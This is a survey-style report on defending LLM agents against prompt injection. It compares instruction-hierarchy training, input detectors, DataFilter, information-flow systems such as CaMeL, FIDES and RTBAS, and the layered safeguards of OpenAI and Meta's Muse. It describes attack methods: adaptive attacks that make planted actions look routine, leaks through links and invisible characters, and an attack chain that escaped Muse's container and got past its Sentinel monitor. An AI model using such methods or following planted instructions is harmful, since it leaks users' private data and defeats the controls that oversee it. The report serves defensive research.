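| GPT-oss 120B | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The other five | 0 of 10 each | 0 of 10 each |

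Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the rules blocked the attack on one model and amplified it on another. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. If the trials were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as GPT-oss's about 3% of the time and one as large as Llama's about 9% of the time. But the trials were not independent, because all ten took place in one conversation, where an early success could influence later replies. The researchers also added text to the attack for the version with rules. The Llama result does show that a list of permitted addresses in the prompt can fail completely. The model has to apply the list, and the attacker can try to make it treat the list as out of date. Software that checked each address against its own copy of the list would avoid this problem because it would not read the review.

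### Training a model to rank its instructions

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks that paired a simple rule in a high-ranking instruction with a lower-ranking message designed to make the model break it. Some rules protected a PIN, a password or the system prompt, while others restricted the output format, for example to JSON.

A second model wrote the conflicting messages and revised them based on GPT-5-Mini's responses. Ordinary code then checked whether each reply followed the rule, and the training rewarded the replies that did.

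A model could score well on such tasks by refusing whenever it saw the word "password". The researchers therefore included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83, and its helpfulness on safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

They then paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. Bounties were usually $510 each, split among those who succeeded. Attackers got the original model to break its rule in 36.2% of their assignments, and the trained model in 11.7%. Adding a monitor, a second copy of the trained model that checked each reply, reduced the trained model's rate to 7.1%. These figures cover all 19 kinds of rule, so they are not leak rates.

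Training produced a large improvement. The monitor's effect is less certain. Attacks succeeded in about 19 of 268 assignments with it and 31 of 265 without it, and chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. If the estimate is right, the monitor still let through roughly six in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and as a copy of the same model, it may well share that model's mistakes.

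This was a developer's test of its own model, but *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in other models, which followed rules well until lower-ranking text contradicted those rules. Training recovered some of the loss, but the benefit varied widely. When the text and rules conflicted, the best training method brought the task-completion score to 70.7 on a Qwen model but only 15.2 on a Llama model.

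### Detectors and DataFilter

Input detectors that miss fewer attacks tend to raise more false alarms. PromptGuard, a small classifier, estimates the probability that a text contains an attack. DataSentinel asks a deliberately vulnerable model to repeat a known string while reading the text, and raises an alarm if the model doesn't repeat it. Both reject the whole text, so a false alarm can stop an agent from finishing an ordinary task.

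Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, instead trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce outside text with any planted instructions deleted. DataFilter also receives the user's request, which it needs because ordinary documents are full of commands, such as a to-do list in an email. An earlier version that did not see the request stopped every attack in one benchmark but also deleted many harmless sentences.

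The researchers made their training data from about 19,000 ordinary examples. They used each one unchanged, to teach the model to leave clean text alone. They also inserted instructions from other examples into the text at various positions. They cut some texts short because early versions of the model tended to invent an ending after deleting an attack.

Across three benchmarks, DataFilter reduced the average success rate of attacks from over 40% to 2.2% and lowered usefulness by about one percentage point. It added less than 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 per task. The table gives results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents with tools. PromptArmor, another defence in the comparison, uses GPT-4.1 to find planted instructions and then deletes them.

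| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Success of the best fixed attack | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 42.5% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 71.1% | 35.7% | 94% |
| DataSentinel | 36.6% | 36.7% | Not reported |
| Delimiters | 77.3% | 32.1% | 99% |
| Repeating the user's request | 82.5% | 21.8% | 95% |
| PromptArmor | 72.2% | 2.5% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 1.2% | 83% |

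DataFilter did best against both kinds of attack while preserving most of the agent's usefulness. But it failed against five in six attacks when the attacker adapted to it, up from about one in 80. Wang and colleagues call this attacker, who knew the system and its defences, an unrealistic but useful worst case. Some of the successful instructions were written to look like a necessary step in the user's task, which made them hard to distinguish from real steps. Adaptive attacks that the researchers wrote by hand succeeded at most 1% of the time, so DataFilter's resistance to adaptive attacks depends on the attacker's skill and effort.

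### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

A fixed test measures a defence's average performance over a list of attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. If a defence stops 98 of 100 listed attacks, the attack success rate is 2%, yet someone who discovers either of the other two can use it every time. The list may also contain attacks written against older models, and developers may have tuned the defence on similar examples.

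Benchmarks can also miss attack techniques. Damianakis and Psounis combined 20 public datasets into a collection of more than 440,000 attack instructions and sorted thousands of them by technique. Widely used benchmarks for agents covered only some of the techniques, and in one public competition, attackers who could adapt favoured the ones that the benchmarks neglected. Only about 2% of the distinct entries in that competition and another achieved their goal, but the failures included earlier attempts by people who later succeeded.

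In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Guo and colleagues' own results show the same gap. Their trained model scored 100% on OpenAI's fixed test of prompt injection, up from 44%. Paid attackers still got it to break its rules in more than a tenth of their assignments. When the researchers trained another model to attack it, the attacking model's success rate kept rising during training. The monitor slowed that rise, although it had seemed to help little against fixed attacks. A fixed test can therefore also undervalue a defence that mainly makes it harder for attackers to adapt.

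### Fewer leaks and a higher cost

Supporters of these methods can reply that few attackers are as capable as a research team. Many attackers copy a published attack or give up early, and some leaks involve no attacker. A defence that an expert can eventually beat may still prevent most leaks.

The tests support this reply. In the April evaluation, putting rules at both ends of the prompt delayed full disclosure from round 9 to round 277, or from about 90 attacks to 2,770. OpenAI's paid attackers also had to work harder. The table combines their success rate per attempt with the earlier assumption that each failed attempt has a 1% chance of locking the attacker out.

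| Model | Success per attempt | Average attempts per success | Chance of success before a lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 1.5% | 67 | 60% |
| After training | 0.4% | 250 | 29% |
| After training, with the monitor | 0.2% | 500 | 17% |

The last two columns are only illustrations, since they treat attempts as independent and the published rates are rounded.

The extra effort required of an attacker also protects a victim less when the attacker can practise elsewhere. Someone who plans to send a malicious email can open an account with the same assistant, refine the message there, and send the victim only the version that works. The victim's employer would then see no failed attempts, though the provider might, because they happen on its service.

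## Tests of systems that control where data can flow

A well-prepared attack may still succeed, so several research groups assume that the model will be misled and use information-flow control to limit the harm. Before the assistant sends a message, opens a page or moves money, ordinary software checks labels that record where the data came from and who may see it. A stranger's instructions may still change what the model writes, but they should not determine where private data goes.

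### One request through CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and others described Google DeepMind's CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The system uses two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, calls them privileged and quarantined. The privileged model plans the work from the user's request, and the quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text.

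Suppose the office manager types "send the report to the address in Bob's email". The privileged model turns this into a short program, roughly as follows:

```
email   = find_email(sender="Bob")
address = quarantined_model("Find the address for the report", email)
report  = get_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The model writes all four lines before any software opens the email, and it refers to the address only by a variable name. This makes planning harder, because CaMeL's program has to handle tool output that the model has never seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output before deciding how to use it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that operators had to add the exact output format to each tool's description.

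An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line:

1. It finds Bob's email and tags the text with its source.
2. It gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The interpreter tags the address as coming from Bob's email.
3. It fetches the report and tags it with the people who may read it.
4. Before sending anything, it runs a policy function. This is a piece of code that inspects the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the action.

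Now suppose Bob has forwarded a stranger's message containing an instruction to send the stranger the whole mailbox. The instruction may influence the quarantined model's output, but that model has no tools, and the program has no line that sends a mailbox. The most the model can do is return the stranger's address instead of the right one. Separating the models doesn't prevent that, so whether the stranger receives the report depends on the policy. A rule that only staff may receive company files would block it. The same rule would also block the report if Bob had correctly named the company's outside accountant, and the manager would have to approve an exception.

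CaMeL builds on the dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in April 2023. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, explain that Willison's version already had a privileged model, a quarantined model and ordinary software that replaced names with real values when it called a tool. But that separation does not distinguish the stranger's address from the right one, so CaMeL adds the tags and the policy check.

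### Labels in FIDES and RTBAS

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft. FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which a model chooses one action, sees the result and chooses the next. Each piece of data carries a label, which can list who may read it and who could have written it. When the agent combines two texts, x and y, the software works out the label of the result:

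readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one file, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both. A confidentiality policy allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it. An integrity policy allows consequential actions, such as payments, only if no untrusted text influenced them.

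With these policies alone, a single stranger's email in the context would make everything the model did next untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables and shows the model only the rest. If a task requires information from a hidden email, the model can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. For example, if a user asked it to check emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the model would first get a yes or no on whether there was a request. A stranger can influence that answer, but it carries at most one bit, which the operator may consider too little to hijack the agent. The meeting's date and guests stay in a variable that goes straight to the calendar, so the stranger could still invent a meeting.

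*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for planning and removes text from its view. Before each action, a screener estimates which parts of the conversation the action depends on. The screener is either another language model or a small neural network that measures how strongly the output depends on each part of the input. Software then combines the secrecy and trust labels of the relevant parts and removes any text that is more secret or less trusted than the combined label.

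Suppose the assistant has read a stranger's email and the manager then asks it to book a room. If the screener classifies the email as irrelevant, its text is deleted before the model chooses an action. A mistake by the screener may make the task fail, but the deleted text can't influence the action. Some tasks need untrusted text. If the user asks the assistant to find a cake recipe on the web and order the ingredients, the web page has to determine what the assistant buys, so RTBAS asks the user first.

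### Agents that can do less

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and they recommend agents that can do less. Their six patterns share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. CaMeL is an example of the pattern they call code-then-execute.

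| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do | Tasks it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model may choose only from a fixed list of actions, and never sees their results | Nothing through the results | Requests the developers did not foresee |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results may not change the planned list of actions | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email | Tasks where a result determines the next step |
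| Map-reduce | A model that reads a document may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for that document | Tasks that do not divide up by document |
| Dual model | The model with tools may not read untrusted text | Change the text inside a variable | Tasks where the planner has to read that text |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted text may not change the program | Change the data the program handles | Tasks that the model can't program in advance |
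| Context minimisation | The user's request may not stay in the context when the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database search | Answers that depend on the user's wording |

An assistant that follows a fixed plan can still leak data. If the user asks it to tidy some files, the plan might contain only a search command and a move command. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that planted text could make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public drive without changing the planned list of actions.

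### What AgentDojo measures

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built the benchmark that researchers have used most often for these systems. It simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks, such as booking a hotel or paying a bill. Each environment also has goals for an attacker, such as obtaining a security code from the user's mail. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives

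40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

security tests. Afterwards, ordinary code examines the simulated environment to see whether, for example, money has left the account. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful attack might mislead it too.

AgentDojo reports the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed correctly under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. The best models in 2024 completed less than 66% of the tasks even with no attack. Other researchers were meant to keep adding attacks to the benchmark, but most later papers used the existing ones.

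A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer tasks and requires agents to change their plans as they work. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it also includes helpful instructions from third parties. A defence that blocks every outside instruction would therefore lose marks for blocking useful ones.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published results for several of these systems. The table combines its figures for CaMeL with results from the FIDES and RTBAS papers.

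| System | Model and year | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3, 2025 | None of the kinds it was designed to stop | 77%, against 84% undefended |
| FIDES | GPT-4o, 2025 | 0, against 152 undefended | 50%, against 84% undefended |
| RTBAS | GPT-4o, 2025 | None that violated its policy | 7 to 10 percentage points below undefended |

Only CaMeL's completion rates are for tasks under attack. The FIDES rates are unweighted averages over the four environments. Willison's dual-model pattern was only a design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analysed ten applications of their patterns but did not benchmark them.

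FIDES reduces task completion much more than its headline result suggests. Costa and colleagues report that with GPT-4o it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent had to obey the same policies, which cut its completion rate from 84% to 42%. FIDES recovered about a fifth of that loss. Switching to o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, raised its completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. With the policy checks off, FIDES was only 6.3% behind a basic agent using o1, so much of the loss with GPT-4o came from that model's difficulty in working with variables.

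RTBAS lost less than 1% of task completion under attack with a language model as its screener and 3% with the neural network. Its main weakness was Slack, where it completed only 22% or 33% of tasks without an attack, depending on the screener. Many of those tasks involve reading an untrusted web page and acting on it. The benchmark had no user to approve such actions, so RTBAS skipped them.

All three systems also cost more to run. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. On the banking tasks, RTBAS roughly doubled the time and the price.

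FIDES's score of zero successful attacks depends on how the researchers scored attacks and labelled data. AgentDojo's own code counted three successes. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases and excluded them because the software had blocked the action, the policy had permitted it, or the attack had only changed some text. They also labelled a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where the benchmark would plant instructions, but an operator has no list of the places an attacker will use.

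Zhong and colleagues assigned labels by general rules, without looking at individual tests. The rules missed one case, in which text written by the user and labelled as trusted contained a possible injection.

### An attacker who knows the rules

These figures come mostly from fixed attacks, which had made filters and trained refusals look much stronger than they were. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether an adaptive attacker could also defeat controls outside the model, which they call out-of-band defences. They tested only Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules. Ordinary software enforces the rules, but a language model writes them and can relax them when tool results seem to require it.

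The attack targeted this model by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, so that the model would add it to the permitted actions. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and attempted eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments. The researchers repeated the whole test three times.

| Environment | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
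|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. In banking, the rates correspond to about four successes in 216 tests with the standard attack and eight with the adaptive one, too few to show a real increase. The office results are weak evidence about Progent, because the small model ignored the planted instructions even without it.

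This was a weak test of an adaptive attacker. Narisetty and colleagues used one handwritten template, and they suspect that making the instruction sound routine also made the agent less likely to follow it. They did not try automated optimisation or an attack that used only permitted actions. Their company, LaunchSafe, is developing security tools based on the same approach, and the study has not been peer reviewed. Progent's own developers had earlier tried adaptive attacks with GPT-4o, and these succeeded 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

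No attack in the June study bypassed the software that enforces Progent's rules. The attacks that succeeded probably did so because the rules allowed the actions they used, though the researchers did not trace each one. Under attack, the protected agent completed 27% of its tasks, compared with 45% for the undefended agent, and made about 15 times as many calls to a model.

### Faults in implementation and design

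Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found leaks in CaMeL by analysing how it tracks data. One leak can occur when a decision based on secret data leaves a value unchanged. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich at the start and removes the mark only if the customer's secret account balance is low. CaMeL makes the mark secret only when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the mark stays public, and the program can send an email that reveals the balance is high.

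An attacker would still need to get CaMeL to run such a program. That should be difficult when the planning model reads only the user's request, but a user might paste in text from a malicious web page, as in Roman Samoilenko's 2023 attack on ChatGPT.

The other leak comes from a loop that restarts the program after a failure. The tracking does not cover this loop. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret. Both leaks occur because the system fails to track a flow, and better software could close them.

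Garby and colleagues wrote a programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and used a proof-checking program to verify that the language's tracking is sound. An agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The proof covers the flow of data between labels, but it can't show that the operator chose the right labels or policies.

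FIDES leaves some flows open by design. It enforces explicit secrecy, which stops private data from passing directly into a public action but allows that data to influence which action comes next. An observer might therefore learn something from the order of an agent's permitted web requests. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially ban any publicly visible action after the agent had read private data. Their model also excludes timing and the size of network messages. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, one of which uses errors that an attacker can trigger.

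A policy can also miss a leak that builds up over several actions. *CaMeLoT* explains that CaMeL checks each tool call when it happens, using the current arguments and their origins. A rule that depends on the sequence of calls, such as a ban on contacting an outside site after opening a payroll file, also needs a record of earlier actions.

### Wrong labels, tired users and false text

Even perfect tracking depends on correct labels. The usual assumption that the user's own message is trustworthy fails when the message contains pasted text. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating it as untrusted would be safer but would block more harmless actions until the developer noticed the omission.

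Asking the user can resolve doubtful cases, but people who receive too many requests may stop reading them. Zhong and colleagues compared systems that ask for approval on 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks involving private data. A system that asked before every action interrupted unnecessarily in 11 tasks. RTBAS did so in three or six, depending on the screener, though it also failed to ask in four tasks where it should have. With the language-model screener, RTBAS completed 40% of the tasks if the user refused every request and 83% if the user approved every one, so more than half of the tasks it could complete depended on the user's approval.

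A user who reads every visible word of a draft before approving it can also miss a leak. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that replies to an attacker's email and hides private data in the draft as invisible characters. The list of permitted readers in FIDES would help here without detecting those characters, because the list for text derived from a colleague's email would not include the attacker.

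Controls on data flow also can't stop a misled model from writing false text. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. A malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient or add another action, but it can rewrite the schedule. CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded this kind of harm from the system's goals. An operator could require every argument of an action to come from trusted data, but then the assistant could not send a summary of outside mail.

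### How much usefulness to give up

Developers of these systems argue that an operator shouldn't have to recognise every attack to stop data theft. Rewording an attack defeated DataFilter, but it doesn't get past a correct rule about who may receive a file. The developers can also argue that many ordinary tasks don't need outside text to choose an action. Costa and colleagues classify 77 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks this way, including 38 of the 40 office tasks. A good enough planner could in principle complete all 77 under FIDES's policies, and models newer than GPT-4o and o1 would probably make fewer planning mistakes.

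The usability objection concerns the other 20 tasks, which a better planner can't always complete. Sixteen of them are in banking and Slack, where users often want the assistant to act on what it reads. For example, one AgentDojo task is to pay a bill described in a file. If the policy treats the file as untrusted, it blocks the payment, even though the user asked for it. FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 98.8% for an undefended agent. Garby and colleagues found a similar loss in CaMeL, whose completion rate on banking tasks halved when they turned on its policy checks.

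Operators also have to label their data, write policies and document their tools. CaMeL requires them to rebuild the agent as well, whereas Progent can check an existing agent's tool calls without changing the agent. AgentDyn retested both on more realistic tasks and, according to Narisetty and colleagues, found problems with assigning policies and with legitimate actions being blocked. An operator who receives enough complaints about refused payments may loosen the policy until it protects very little.

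The objection is therefore much stronger for an assistant that has to act on whatever arrives than for one that manages a calendar. Operators can recover some of the lost tasks by checking outside data against a trusted record. For example, if the supplier, account number and amount on a bill matched an order the company had already approved, ordinary software could let the assistant pay it without asking.

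## How providers combine layers, and what their records show

Providers of general-purpose assistants can't block every action that outside text influences, because customers want the assistant to pay bills and answer mail. Instead, they combine partial safeguards and try to limit the damage when an attack gets through. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules to follow, but also caps refunds in software because it expects some customers to fool the worker.

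### One request, layer by layer

Suppose the office manager asks her assistant to summarise the morning's mail, check a supplier's price online and send the supplier a reply. One of the emails contains an instruction that a stranger planted. A fully layered product would give the operator eight chances to prevent or limit a leak.

The earliest layer takes effect before the model reads anything, when software limits the data it can reach. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise checking a user's permissions before the retrieval search, so that a file the user isn't allowed to open can't influence the results. Passwords can also stay out of the model's context. AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant* describes how Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026, gives the model placeholders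 for passwords and access tokens. Software substitutes the real ones only when a request goes out to the network.

An input detector then examines the emails. OpenAI has little faith in this layer against well-developed attacks, and compares spotting one to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. Meta does use such detectors. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that a separate set of models and classifiers inspects the main model's inputs and outputs. These run outside the compartment where the agent works, which should prevent a misled agent from switching them off.

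The text now reaches the main model, which its developers have trained to resist planted instructions. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail at this stage because the model refuses, but it gives no count.

If the model does follow the stranger's instruction, limits on its tools restrict what it can do. The manager's request only requires reading one price page and sending one reply, so the software could withhold every other tool and allow mail only to the supplier. An outbound-request control checks each web address before the assistant contacts it. The display needs a similar check, because an image or link shown there can also carry data out. An output filter can look for known secrets at the same point.

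A provider can make the display safe only in its own app. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* warns that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram may automatically fetch a preview of any link that an agent writes. If the link contains private data, the preview request sends it out before anyone clicks. PromptArmor, which sells security services, found that the agent OpenClaw was exposed to this by default when used through Telegram.

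The assistant then asks the manager to approve the reply before it goes out. Natanzi and Tang would also log which documents the model retrieved, what it asked each tool to do, which policy decisions the software made and what the user approved. With this log, the operator could trace a leak to the stranger's email, delete any memory the email had planted and cancel an exposed password. The log also holds secrets, so they recommend redacting it and limiting how long the operator keeps it.

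Companies concentrate on different layers. OpenAI's published account focuses on what leaves ChatGPT, and Meta's on isolating the agent. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot got past an input classifier, link and image filters, and a list of trusted image sites. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent that works on the user's own computer, runs inside a virtual machine meant to isolate it from the rest of the system. In July 2026, The Hacker News reported a flaw that could let the agent escape the virtual machine and reach files on the user's Mac.

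### Fixed rules and statistical defences

Natanzi and Tang separate deterministic controls, such as tool permissions, spending limits and lists of allowed network addresses, from probabilistic ones, such as training, warnings in the prompt and detectors. They prefer a deterministic control wherever the rule can be coded in software outside the model. They suggest letting untrusted text supply evidence or a draft but not directly authorise an action outside the system. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to send a file somewhere, the software should block the transfer unless the user has independently asked for it.

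They count human approval among the deterministic controls, which is only partly right, because software can reliably make the assistant wait for an answer but can't ensure that the person reads the question before answering.

A deterministic control can also fail by correctly applying a wrong rule. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* describes a service that trusted any request carrying a certain label, because only a local program was supposed to be able to add it. When Meta moved the system, a second relay let outside requests carry the label too. About four months before launch, a researcher used this flaw, without any model error, to reach conversations and access tokens on machines that Meta's staff were using to test Muse. Meta shut the service down and paid the researcher $300,000.

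Layers that work well separately can also fail in combination. In their survey, Natanzi and Tang describe a malicious document that influences the retrieval search, distorts a summary, triggers a tool and finally hides the evidence in a report. A test of any one layer would cover only part of that attack. They present this as an argument and do not measure how often such attacks happen, but the chain of flaws in Muse was a later, real example of several layers failing in one attack.

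### OpenAI's check on links

OpenAI's link safeguard belongs to the outbound-request layer. OpenAI judged a list of trusted sites inadequate because a trusted site may redirect the request to an untrusted one, as Bing's links did in Tenable's attack. A strict list would also produce many warnings about harmless sites, and users who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

The safeguard described in January 2026 instead lets ChatGPT load a page or an image automatically only if the independent crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise the agent must try another site, or the user sees the address with a warning that it may contain information from the conversation.

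The reasoning is that an address known to the public independently of a conversation is unlikely to contain anything private from it. This covers more than OpenAI's ban on altered addresses, introduced in August 2025:

| Address the agent tries to open | Ban on altered addresses | Public-index check |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's public price page | Opens it | Opens it |
| The same address with a line from an email added | Blocks it | Blocks it or warns the user |
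| An unlisted page whose address the attacker supplied in full | Opens it | Blocks it or warns the user |
| A page on the attacker's site that the crawler has already recorded | Opens it | Opens it |

The third row shows the important difference. The ban let ChatGPT open a complete address that an attacker had written, which is how ZombieAgent worked. The index check uses a record that a planted email can't change. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that OpenAI's repair for ZombieAgent already used a similar test, under which ChatGPT could open a link from an email if the link appeared in a well-known public index.

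An attacker can still encode data in ChatGPT's choice of indexed pages. Johann Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red that attacks have become more complex, but that leaking a few bits still looks straightforward. He also worries that OpenAI may not apply its new link check everywhere. The earlier check was missing from its Mac and iPhone apps, and he points out that some developers at the company may not know about the new one. OpenAI's March account lists several places where the new check applies, including the Atlas browser and the searches and page visits in Deep Research. A new product would need the same protection from launch.

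The check also interferes with some ordinary tasks. A link to a hotel booking or a privately shared document may be unique to one person, so a public crawler should never have visited it. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT accepts an address for the rest of the session if the user enters it directly, so the manager could paste in the booking link herself. The same exception might let through an attacker's address hidden in a longer text that she pasted without reading closely.

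OpenAI claims only that the safeguard stops the agent from quietly leaking private data through the address itself. A page that passes the check may still contain false information or planted instructions.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that OpenAI previewed in February 2026, places tighter limits on outbound requests. By June, OpenAI was making it available to personal accounts, including free ones. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, quotes the company's explanation that the setting targets "the final stage of data exfiltration". The model can still read a planted instruction in an uploaded file or a cached web page, and the instruction can still affect its answer.

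In the office example, the stranger might therefore make the summary give the wrong price but would find it much harder to get the manager's mail. Restricting network access is a sensible way to guard against theft because the assistant can still summarise and draft, whereas it would be nearly useless to her if it couldn't read either private data or outside text. Willison particularly likes that the restrictions are deterministic and don't depend on another model that an attacker could mislead.

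He also concludes from the setting's existence that ChatGPT's defaults do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that Lockdown Mode is not meant for everyone. He recommended it to people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle, and said that for them the protection is worth the lost functions.

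This is a reasonable way to divide users if people know which group they belong to. A journalist with confidential sources probably does, but the office manager may not think of herself as a target, even though her mailbox holds her suppliers' prices, which could interest any of their competitors.

### The companies' own figures

The few figures that OpenAI and Meta have published about attacks measure different things. All of those below are self-reported.

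| Company | What it measured | Result | Number of attempts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One email attack on ChatGPT from 2025 | Worked 50% of the time | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Detection of one web-page attack on Muse | Detected the original and 100 variations | Apparently 101 | Detectors on |

The email attack in the top row closely resembles ShadowLeak, whose final version always worked in Radware's tests. OpenAI may have tested an earlier version, or the same one under different conditions. A 50% success rate would still be very high for an attack that costs one email. If ten employees each received the message and asked a similar question, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be

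1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9%

The attack in Meta's row used a web page that imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool, and Meta paid $90,000 for the report. If Meta's detectors missed none of 101 test cases, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of thumb for error-free trials. That estimate applies only to variations similar to those Meta tried. eWEEK notes that Meta gave no false-positive rate and no independent check. The false-positive rate matters because a detector that rejected every web page would also catch all 101 attacks.

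By 2 November 2026, outsiders had sent more than 630 reports to Meta's bug bounty programme, and Meta had accepted 64 as valid and paid about $1.2 million. Researchers don't normally report failed attempts, so the accepted share, about a tenth, doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. The valid reports covered authentication, filters, and phone and desktop apps as well as prompt injection, so testing the model alone would have missed many of the ways into the product.

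One accepted report concerned a filter that was supposed to remove one-time passcodes from emails before the agent could read them. The filter depended on how the passcode was written, and text in an unusual format got past it. The finder received $90,000. SearchLeak had shown that a single subject line containing such a passcode could be worth stealing, so the filter was protecting the right information.

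### How Muse's layers failed in one attack

Meta assumed from the start that attackers might take control of the agent, and Sheasha writes that the company designed Muse to limit the damage if they did. Each user gets a separate virtual machine on Meta's servers. The agent, its tools and the user's working files are kept in a container on that machine, a restricted compartment whose administrator has no special rights outside it. The safety models and the store of real credentials are on the same virtual machine but outside the container. Every interaction with the outside world has to pass through Sentinel, a program the agent can't override.

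In November 2026 the security company NebuSec published an attack on this arrangement. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* explains that the attack began with a malicious web page. Muse uses the Chromium browser to turn pages into PDFs, and when the researchers got Muse to export their page, they could run their own code inside the container. They then used a weakness in how Sentinel handled outgoing requests to send the user's conversation history and stored memories to an outside server. According to El Balad's *ثغرة خطيرة في مساعد ميتا ميوز*, the user saw no request for consent.

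The researchers could also change the conversation history and memories, and so Muse's record of what the user had said. Finally, they used flaws in the Linux operating system to escape the container and take full control of the virtual machine. This gave them the login credentials and removed the remaining restrictions on outgoing traffic.

| Layer | What it contained | What it did not contain |
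|---|---|---|
| Container | The researchers' code, until they exploited the flaws in Linux | History and memories, which they could reach before escaping |
| Credential store | Real credentials, while the researchers were still inside the container | Credentials, once they controlled the virtual machine |
| Sentinel | Traffic that did not use its weakness, until the escape | The first theft of history and memories; all traffic after the escape |
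| User's approval | Nothing in this attack | The transfer, which triggered no request for consent |
| Separate virtual machines | The damage, as far as the researchers took it | Everything belonging to the affected user |

Training the model not to trust planted instructions would have helped little once the page was running code, because the code could act whether or not the model followed those instructions. The model might have refused to export the page as a PDF, but that is an ordinary request.

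The container gave some protection, because the researchers needed further flaws to get from the agent's files to its credentials. But once they controlled the virtual machine, credential protection and traffic monitoring failed together. A container shares the core of its operating system, the kernel, with the machine it runs on, so a flaw in the kernel can defeat every safeguard on that machine at once, even safeguards that seem independent. If Meta enforced the outgoing-traffic rules on a separate machine, an attacker who took over the user's virtual machine would still have to get past them. The credentials would also be safer on a separate machine, although an attacker who controlled the agent could still ask to use them.

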